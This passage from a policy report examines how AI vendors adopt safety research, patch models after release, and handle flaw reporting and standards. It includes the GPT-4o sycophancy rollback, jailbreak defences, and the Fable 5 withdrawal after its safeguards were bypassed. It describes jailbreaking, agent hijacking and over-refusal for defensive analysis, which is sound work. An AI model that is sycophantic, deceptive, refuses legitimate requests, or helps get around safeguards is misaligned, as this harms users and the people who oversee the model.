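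After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or the testers' judgement. These commitments came only after a public failure, more than two years after the first of Anthropic's papers.

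### What companies use and what they study

Companies most often adopt safeguards that fit easily into how they already build models. Bengio and colleagues find that almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they invent attacks and train the model to resist them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that monitoring deployed models is nearly as common, although some companies do it much more rigorously than others.

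Adversarial training is widely used and has made successful attacks take considerably more effort, but it hasn't solved the problem. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. Adversarial training works best against attacks that somebody has already thought of, so developers keep updating it as attackers find new ones.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that two much-discussed research areas, formal verification and interpretability, had seen little use in production. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to work out what it is doing. By July, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, some leading developers had begun to use interpretability to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models while they run. It remains unclear, they add, whether these methods work better than simpler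 ones.

The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. Companies could share filters that remove such images from training data, and no developer gains by keeping them in. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards and adoption, and the ease with which users can remove safeguards from open-weight models.

Companies' choice of research topics also affects which safeguards are available to adopt. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five large AI companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias and ethics now comes mostly from universities.

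Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation and invented facts. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. They counted six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural topics, which include sycophancy, persuasion and addiction. Only four papers in the collection examined content moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in products.

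These numbers probably overstate the neglect somewhat. A keyword search misses papers that use different words, and the collection lacks research that companies keep private as well as some well-known published work, including the main InstructGPT paper. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than universities did (16% against 12%). Still, the companies have nearly all the data on how people use their products, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence that could hurt sales or help somebody sue them.

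The few papers that existed before the trouble with GPT-4o had already identified the problem, so more papers would not necessarily have prevented it. In its summary, the *Singapore Consensus* says more broadly that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

The main text makes the more cautious claim that "some" incidents could "likely" have been prevented with established techniques, such as adjusting a model's instructions, further training, deliberate attacks before release, and monitoring. It doesn't list the incidents or estimate their share, so this is the judgement of a well-informed group rather than a measurement. Prevention also looks easier in hindsight, when everybody knows which test to run. The GPT-4o update is a good example of what the group describes, but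 one example can't show whether "many" or "some" is right.

### Why some research gets used and some doesn't

Commercial usefulness explains much of why some safety research reaches deployed models. Human feedback made models pleasant to use, and the instruction hierarchy made it less risky to build a business on them. A sycophancy test offered no such benefit, at least in the short run, because it might have stopped the release of a model that users liked. Constitutional classifiers fit this explanation less well, since few paying customers gain anything when a chatbot refuses to discuss chemical weapons. Anthropic adopted them anyway, so fear of a catastrophe, or of being blamed for one, can sometimes motivate adoption without customer demand.

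Cost explains less than one might expect about which safety measures companies adopt. Anthropic accepted an expensive safeguard and then worked to make it cheaper. OpenAI lacked a test that would have cost far less, since it requires running only a few thousand prompts once before each release. If the model had done badly, delaying its release would have been a larger burden than paying for the test.

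All three techniques in the table first reached customers through a company that had helped invent them, partly because the inventors had access to the model and wanted their work used. But it probably matters more whether somebody has the job of turning research into a launch requirement. OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance worked at the same company as the people who launched GPT-4o, and their work still didn't reach the launch process in time. Techniques can also spread beyond the companies that invented them, as adversarial training has to nearly every leading developer.

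Secrecy may slow this kind of spread. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of the large AI companies. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some papers on generative AI back for six months. Researchers at Anthropic described weighing the value of publishing against the effort and, in one account, the commercial harm. The essay suggests several selfish motives, such as hiding a safety technique the company considers too expensive so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. It also acknowledges that these motives are partly speculative, and that lack of time and fear of helping attackers may explain most of the silence. The research on sycophancy was public, so secrecy can't explain the GPT-4o case.

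Sometimes a company is right not to adopt a technique. Unlearning can damage useful knowledge without reliably removing dangerous knowledge. A mathematical proof that holds only under test conditions could give people false confidence. If interpretability turns out to be no better than a simple test, the money would be better spent on the test. A company that doesn't use a published technique is therefore not necessarily negligent, and a standard that forced companies to adopt new methods early could lock in bad ones.

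How mature a method needs to be depends on how the company uses it. A technique that changes the model for hundreds of millions of people needs strong evidence. A test that only prompts the company to look again before launch can be much rougher, because a false alarm wastes a few days. The sycophancy tests of 2023 were probably good enough for that purpose.

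## Correcting a model after release

Launch tests miss some faults, and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model, so vendors have to correct models that people already use. They often call this patching. As with software, they find a fault, release a fix and watch for problems, but a change to a model's behaviour is harder to target and check than a software patch.

### How a behavioural fix differs from a patch

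OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check to the code, and anyone could scan a server to see whether the flaw was gone. Engineers can rarely fix a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters, the numbers set during training, and they usually can't identify the few that make it answer a dangerous question. Instead, they train the model on examples of better behaviour or add a filter, then try to find out in which situations the correction works.

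This is difficult because people can word the same request in countless ways. Somebody who tests n randomly chosen wordings and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the model might still fail one time in a hundred. This estimate also assumes that the test wordings resemble the ones people will use, but an attacker looks for wordings the vendor didn't test.

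A model's responses also vary by chance, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. OpenAI (2026) pays outsiders to report safety flaws, but it accepts a method of hijacking an AI agent only if the method works at least half the time. Some such rule is necessary to keep staff from spending too much time on flukes, but a method that works two times in five may still be useful to an attacker.

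A correction can also damage behaviour that was fine before. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that patching weaknesses can lead to "over-refusal", where a model refuses legitimate requests such as medical questions. Software patches break things too, but a programmer can usually confine a change to one function.

### Five ways to intervene

The narrowest measure is to act against an account. The vendor can end a session, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, suspend the user or, in severe cases, contact the police. This can stop one person quickly, but the fault remains in the model for everyone else.

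Changing a model's standing instructions takes almost no work and has an immediate effect. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its instructions first and then restored the previous version of the model. However, a model may not follow its instructions reliably. Businesses that build their own products on the model also often write their own instructions, so a change to the vendor's chatbot may not help their users.

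To update a filter, the vendor has to retrain only the smaller model that does the screening, not the main model. A filter can also redirect requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5, for example, pass blocked requests to a less capable model.

Retraining the main model can correct the behaviour itself, but it is the slowest and most expensive of these repairs. The vendor should also repeat much of its launch testing, because retraining may have changed other behaviour.

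Finally, the vendor can withdraw the model. This works even when nobody understands the fault, but every user loses the model, including the great majority who did nothing wrong.

### Filters that adapt to new attacks

Most of the research on fast corrections is about filters. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well five defences could adapt after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. They used six types of jailbreak against three language models. For each type, another model turned the observed examples into about 1,000 similar ones, which the defences used to adapt.

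Retraining the input filter worked best. After training on one example of each attack type, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. These are very good results, but the filter was weaker against new wordings. The variants kept 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that the familiar attacks kept. A defence that searched for patterns in the text also did well on familiar attacks, but its performance fell much more on the variants.

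Peng and colleagues assumed that a vendor that failed to stop a jailbreak could still recognise it afterwards, but in practice somebody has to notice it. The attackers in their paper also didn't spend weeks studying the new filter, as real attackers might.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic adopted the method for Claude Opus 4. The company aimed to strengthen its filters within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat. To find jailbreaks, it relied on slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and firms that watch public forums and black markets.

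Filters need this kind of upkeep even if nobody reports a dramatic failure. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data and found that it became less accurate over the next nine months, as vendors trained their models against old attacks and users found new ones. Paying people to label new examples every week is expensive, but the paper found that a detector could learn from its own labels instead, because the attacks changed slowly enough for regular retraining to keep up.

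*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual prompts and learns from them. The filter needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, with little loss on familiar prompts. But a harmful request about a subject missing from the filter's training can be written in ordinary language, so it may not look unusual.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on subjects of this kind. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 out of 100 on one of them, a type of political misinformation, while their own system scored 99. The measure counts both missed harm and false alarms. The text did not trigger AdaptiveGuard's detector, so it never adapted. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival system, but the explanation for AdaptiveGuard's low score is plausible.

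Their system maintains a commercial filter sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a failure and collecting at least 30 examples of it. AI models then write roughly 4,000 training examples in five hours. Another three hours go into checking these and choosing the ones that the current filter gets wrong or that are hard for it, plus some easier ones. Retraining takes six hours, which brings the total to 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second kind of training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

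A new version is ready for release if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Programmers use similar "regression tests" to check that a patch hasn't broken what used to work. Sangfor's fourth update still lowered the filter's score on a general test of content moderation from 77.8 to 73.8. The release rule allowed this drop because it covered only the specific threats the filter had already learned. The next update recovered most of the loss.

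Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Sangfor's staff had previously dealt with three or four a month, about half that rate. The system failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and people took over. It also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it wouldn't catch an attack that develops over a long conversation.

The 16 hours start when staff confirm a failure, so they exclude any time attackers used it unnoticed. They don't seem to include the review before release either. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass that review. Full automation would be faster, but Sangfor keeps a person at the start because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

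### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners.

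The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The newsletter *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m. requests from developers' software to both models were failing, with a message that pointed to an older model. Anthropic had removed a model from worldwide use in less than five hours. By comparison, some websites still hadn't installed the Heartbleed patch two months after its release.

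Restoring the model took much longer. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and most users got Fable 5 back the next day, though customers using it through other companies' cloud services waited longer. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

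A software patch that worked 99% of the time would be a poor one, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the company says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it could suspend an account that keeps trying.

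It is less clear that the withdrawal protected anyone. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, removing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government, whose order gave no details, may have worried that the technique would also unlock something worse.

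Vendors can also correct a safeguard that is too strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help somebody make a weapon. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology-related requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, but in August professional biologists were still waiting for the filter to be loosened for them. Starting strict and loosening later seems sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, as long as the vendor does loosen the filter.

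### Hosted models and fixed versions

Anthropic could act so quickly because it or its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran Fable 5. An Android update depends on several companies, and a server patch depends on whoever runs each server. When the vendor of a hosted model changes the service, all users get the change, including those who have never heard of the fault.

A mistake reaches everyone as fast as a correction does. Staged release can limit the damage, but OpenAI's trial of the faulty GPT-4o shows that this works only if the trial measures something that would reveal the mistake.

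Businesses often don't want these changes. Suppose an insurer uses a model to copy dates and amounts from 10,000 claims a day. A new version might be better in nearly every way but write dates in a different order. The insurer's other software might then reject the claims or, worse, misread them. If this affected 1% of claims, there would be 100 errors a day. To prevent this, the insurer has to test each new version on its own documents and perhaps rewrite its instructions to the model. This work costs money and may bring no visible benefit if the old version already worked well enough.

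Users especially dislike changes they can't see. Fortune (2026) reports a wave of complaints earlier in the year after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said made it worse. Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that silently weakened its answers when it detected certain kinds of AI development work. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document, according to *Grounded*. After developers reacted angrily, the company apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever the safeguard activated, but it kept the restriction. Secrecy can make a safeguard harder for attackers to study, but it leaves honest users unable to tell a safety measure from a fault in their own software.

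Many vendors therefore let business customers stay on a chosen version of a model, which does not change until the vendor retires it. This gives the deployer time to test, but brings back patch latency. Suppose an insurer chooses a version in January, the vendor releases a corrected one in March, and the old version retires in December. If the insurer waits until December to switch, it will use a model with a known fault for nine months.

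The retirement date at least ends the delay, because no deployer can keep using the old version once the vendor switches it off. An unpatched server, by contrast, can run for years. An early date shortens the exposure but forces customers to rush their tests, and may drive some of them to models they can download and keep. A vendor could set an earlier date for a version with a dangerous fault than for one that is merely old.

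In the meantime, the vendor can usually still update the filter around a fixed version. This protects the public, but it means the "fixed" product can still change. If the filter starts sending a programmer's debugging requests to a weaker model, the programmer will notice a difference even if Fable 5's parameters are the same.

### Models that nobody can recall

The vendor of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and take the old one off its website, but it can't change or delete the copies that people have already downloaded. The table compares how far each intervention reaches.

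| Intervention | Typical speed | Main drawback | Reaches a fixed hosted version? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account action | Minutes to days | Leaves the fault in place | Yes | No |
| Standing instructions | Hours | The model may not follow them | Only where the vendor's instructions apply | No |
| Filter | Hours to weeks | False alarms and running costs | Usually | Only if the deployer installs it |
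| Retraining | Usually weeks or more | Side effects and repeated testing | Only when the deployer changes version | Only if the deployer downloads the new version |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Everyone loses the model | Yes | No |

Safeguards inside a downloaded model are also easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum says that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can quickly undo a model's safety training, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples. A vendor that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service can screen the customer's examples and test the model before and after, but nobody can do this for a copy on somebody's own computer.

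Most people who fine-tune an open model presumably just want it to handle something like legal documents or a particular language. Their versions don't change when the original vendor corrects its model. The maker of a legal version, for example, has to hear about the correction, repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, test the result and publish it, and then everyone who uses the legal version has to switch. If somebody has built a further model on the legal version, the process starts again. As with Android, a fix can stop at any point in the chain, and here no company has a duty to pass it on.

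The number of models makes correction hard to manage. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, reported that its collection of generative AI models grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024, according to François and colleagues. A vendor could ask users in its licence to report modified versions or install important updates, but it would have to find those who don't. If the documentation for a modified model doesn't name the exact version it came from, even a careful user can't tell whether a newly discovered fault affects it.

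Downloading a model also has safety advantages. François and colleagues point out that developers who control the whole system are protected from unexpected updates. They can also add a safeguard without waiting for the vendor. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and several comparable filters are free to download. A hospital with good engineers could therefore protect an open model well and keep that protection current. But a criminal can leave the filter out, and a small firm may not know it needs one. An open-weight vendor should therefore be more certain of its safeguards before release than a vendor that can quickly withdraw its model.

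### Reporting flaws in AI models

Vendors can correct only the faults they know about, and outsiders find many of those faults. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable. *FLARE-AI*, a 2026 follow-up by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, compares 12 reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It concludes that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" its equivalent in software.

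Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that reporting channels existed, or which one to use. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. The forms range from seven fields to 53 and classify harm in different ways, so a report written for one company doesn't fit another's form. Most collect the model's name but not details such as its version or the product through which the person used it. Without these, the vendor's engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault. Few include guidance on images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal to submit even as evidence.

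Sharing flaw reports between companies is a larger problem, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact each company separately or leave some of them exposed.

Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a free online form with six required questions and up to 30 in total. It produces a machine-readable report that users can download or send to any number of developers, government agencies and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central channel for reporting unfixed flaws could attract attackers, which is partly why the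 system doesn't store reports.

Companies have expanded their own programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI has run one for conventional security flaws since April 2023 and had paid rewards for 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month it opened a public programme for safety flaws, such as hijacked agents. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI accepts through private campaigns on particular dangers. In July it made its biology campaign a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Excluding jailbreaks from the public programme probably saves OpenAI from thousands of reports about rude language, but someone who finds a serious jailbreak on a subject other than biology may have no paid way to report it.

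AI lacks a common severity score like the one that helps software companies decide what to fix first. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings run from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

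The draft lets a company raise the rating when no fix is likely soon. A disclosure deadline is little use then, because publishing a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop would mostly help attackers. With an open-weight model, even a fix released quickly leaves the old copies exposed, so a warning meant to get careful deployers to add a filter also reveals to everyone else what those copies can be made to do. A researcher could give deployers a general description and keep the working method private, but would first need a way to identify the deployers.

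## How standards themselves go out of date

Vendors can correct a hosted model within hours, but the standards they follow often stay the same for years. A standard can go out of date in three ways.

Sometimes the technology changes and a standard no longer describes it. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms of AI, came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. An amendment on generative AI passed its ballot only in late 2025, with comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce.

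The threat can also change while the technology stays the same. The US government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977 used keys with about 72 quadrillion possible values. By 1998 campaigners could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found the right key in under three days. A bank's data were no longer safe even if it used the standard correctly.

Standards also go out of date when someone finds a better practice. For years, many security rules made staff change their passwords every few months. Researchers found that people responded by picking weak passwords or changing a single digit of the old one, and in 2017 NIST advised against routine changes. Companies whose customers or auditors still used the old rule had to keep following it.

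Standards need updating fastest when a new threat appears, because complying with the old text gives people false confidence. Updates that add a better practice can often wait for the next scheduled revision. Most standards bodies, however, follow the same timetable whatever the reason for the update.

### How a text gets revised

At least every five years, ISO asks its members whether to keep, revise or withdraw a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due for review by the end of 2028. A committee can start earlier, but revision is slow, and certified companies then get extra time to switch to the new edition. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, appeared in October 2022 with a three-year transition, so a company could hold a valid certificate to the 2013 edition until October 2025, when the text was twelve years old.

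Laws and contracts can refer to one edition of a standard (a dated reference) or to whichever edition is the latest (an undated reference). Undated references keep a law current without any work by legislators, but they let a private committee change what the law requires. Dated references avoid this but can go out of date. For example, FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption modules, relies on the 2012 edition of an ISO standard, an edition that ISO replaced in 2025.

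The EU uses dated references for harmonised standards. The European Commission's decision of October 2026 covers EN 18286:2026, so a later edition would bring no presumption of conformity until the Commission had assessed it and published a new reference. The Commission has to take this step seriously because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission told the Ombudsman's inquiry that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. Even after a reference is published, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it. These checks let elected governments keep some control, but they make every update take longer.

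Some standards have no editions. The editors of HTML, the language of web pages, change its specification almost every day. This works because browser makers update their products constantly and nobody needs a certificate. But an auditor or a judge has to know what the text required on a particular date. A standard could combine a stable rule with a list that changes often. For example, it might require vendors to test each model against a current catalogue of attacks, and let a small team update the catalogue every month. That team would have a good deal of power, since adding an attack could delay a product.

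### Why the EU's AI standards were late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's harmonised standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research, more than a year before the Act was published. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, could begin the work in earnest only after legislators had adopted the Act. That left less than a year until the first deadline, in April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a new one in August.

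Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, gives several reasons: JTC 21 is unusually large and diverse, its resources are limited, and the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established methods. ETUC reported from the committee's November 2025 meeting that Commission officials put much of the blame on a shortage of technical experts. The risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The Commission had also found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that its drafters were rewriting it.

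Such delays also happen outside AI. Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade. But standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products and takes full effect in December 2027, seem to be going better. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) reports that ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, expected to finish 17 standards for the Act by December 2026. These cover areas such as encryption and security updates, in which engineers have decades of experience. If Smith is right about the lack of established methods, that experience could explain much of the difference, though ETSI's date was still a plan.

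### Speed against consensus

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups could then make final comments on each draft before a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment.

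A European standard normally goes to a formal vote after the enquiry. Under the new measures, a draft that passed the enquiry would skip this vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. A national body that supported a draft overall but spotted a mistake in one clause might therefore see the mistake published. Unless the Commission caught it before publishing the reference to the standard, companies that followed the faulty clause would be presumed to comply with the law until a new edition appeared.

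Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where experts disagree most and a small group could most easily impose its own view. The experts' employers also matter more when there are fewer experts, and outsiders can't easily find out who those employers are. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and learned that the responsible department held no documents showing them.

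Requiring consensus also has drawbacks. It gives a committee's most reluctant members a veto, and companies have no standard to follow until everyone agrees. Supporters of the measures could also argue that a flawed first edition is easier to improve than a draft that is never published. That is fair if the second edition follows quickly. The boards promised that work on it would start immediately after the first was published, but it would need a new enquiry and a new assessment by the Commission.

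The measures have done little to speed up the standards so far. The boards wanted them by the last quarter of 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, EN 18286, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July and the Commission published the reference on 14 October. But this draft was already about to enter its public enquiry when the boards acted. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets as still in development in July. In late October, European Parliament Research found that no other requested standard had followed EN 18286 into the Official Journal.

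### Does postponement reward delay?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the Act's high-risk duties to the availability of standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available, and no later than fixed final dates. On 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to drop the link and keep the final dates.

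Stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

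Industry argued for postponement, saying companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. DIGITALEUROPE says firms typically need at least 12 months to build a standard into their products once the Commission has cited it. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Small companies would have had particular trouble complying because they can't afford lawyers to work out what a broad legal requirement means for their product.

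Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay. The people the Act is meant to protect, such as job applicants and borrowers, have to wait up to 16 months longer. Postponement can also reward companies for slowing down the standards. Suppose compliance costs a vendor €100,000 a month, and one of its engineers sits on the drafting committee. Under the Commission's original proposal, each month the committee was late could have saved the vendor €100,000, up to the final date. With fixed dates, a late standard saves the vendor nothing and leaves it less time to prepare.

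The final law therefore creates better incentives than the proposal did. However, vendors that have seen legislators move a date once may reasonably expect them to do it again. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone on JTC 21 deliberately slowed the work, and the shortage of experts seems enough to explain the delay. But deliberate delay would be hard to detect, because an objection raised for commercial reasons looks much like one raised for technical reasons.

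The same problem could return in 2027. Several of the missing standards may not arrive until April of that year, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. If the Commission then takes three months to publish the references, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have about five months before the December deadline, rather than the 12 that DIGITALEUROPE says they need.

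The Commission has two ways to respond without moving the date again. CADE reports that the Commission was preparing non-binding guidelines for companies to use until the standards are ready. The Commission could also write "common specifications", technical requirements that the Act allows it to adopt when standards fail to appear. The threat of common specifications would probably discourage delay more than guidelines would, since a committee that took too long would lose control of the text. But the Commission would need experts to write them, and it has already found that experts are scarce.

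The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also gives vendors a reason to leave old designs alone. A single unit lawfully sold before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For other systems, a vendor could hurry a product to market in November 2027 and then avoid redesigning it, even to make it safer. DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to clarify that limited updates don't end the exemption. That would remove a reason to avoid small fixes, but if the rule were too loose, a vendor could replace most of a system one piece at a time and remain exempt.

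### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose models much faster. Drafting began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the text and didn't need everyone's agreement. The code was also easier to write than the standards for high-risk systems, because its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most capable models, while JTC 21's standards have to cover everything from recruitment software to medical devices.

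By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but must show that it complies in some other way.

The code is meant to be reviewed at least every two years, compared with five for an ISO standard. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. According to the regulation, this step isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and bring no presumption of conformity. Removing it may make the code easier to update, but the EU can't simply replace slow standards with fast codes, because a text that gives companies legal protection needs closer scrutiny.

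Some of the speed came from leaving questions open. The code requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture", for example, but doesn't specify exactly what this involves. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the legal analysis published by DG CNECT set out to interpret this part of it. The analysis considers the wording, related law and the purpose of each measure, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Leaving such details until later can be sensible, since an interpretation is easier to change than the code itself, but signatories had to act without one in the meantime.

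### When a certificate stands in the way of a fix

Certification can keep an old version of a product in use even when a better one is known. FIPS 140 is a clear example. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must do so with components, called modules, that have passed this standard. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and issue a certificate.

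The certificate covers only the version of the module that the laboratory tested. If the vendor changes the code to fix a flaw, the new version isn't covered. Small changes that don't affect security need only a light review, but others can require new tests and another wait. An agency may then have to choose between satisfying the auditor with a certified module that has a known flaw and using the patched one, which is usually safer but has no certificate.

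OpenSSL's developers released version 3.1.2 of their encryption software in August 2023. Its module received a certificate 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month the developers ended support for the whole 3.1 series. Users could combine the certified module with a newer version of OpenSSL, so they could fix flaws in the rest of the software and still use a certified module. Heartbleed, an earlier flaw, was outside the module certified at the time. Keeping the certified part small therefore limits the problem, but it doesn't help when the flaw is inside that part.

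Laboratories testing against FIPS 140 found security flaws in nearly half of the first 164 modules that vendors submitted, according to a NIST review. Without the tests, agencies would probably have bought many of these modules with the flaws. But urgent repairs must also go through part of this process, which was designed to examine new modules thoroughly.

NIST offers a shorter review for changes that fix publicly known flaws, has issued interim certificates to reduce the backlog, and is working on automated tests. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, went further in 2025 and allowed providers to use patched versions of validated modules. This lets providers apply fixes before the paperwork is done, but it means trusting the vendor not to introduce a new mistake, at least until somebody tests the patched version.

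The standard itself has also changed slowly. FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001. NIST approved its successor, FIPS 140-3, in 2019 and scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep modules on this list in existing systems if they accept the risk, but shouldn't choose them for new ones. A fixed retirement date stops the old standard from lingering indefinitely, but it also sends many vendors to the same laboratories at once, which makes the queue longer.

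Certificates tied to one version would work even worse for AI safeguards. Sangfor's system dealt with 14 new threats in three months. If approving each updated filter took a month, about five more threats would arrive in that time. Management-system certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 avoid this problem only because they don't certify a particular model.

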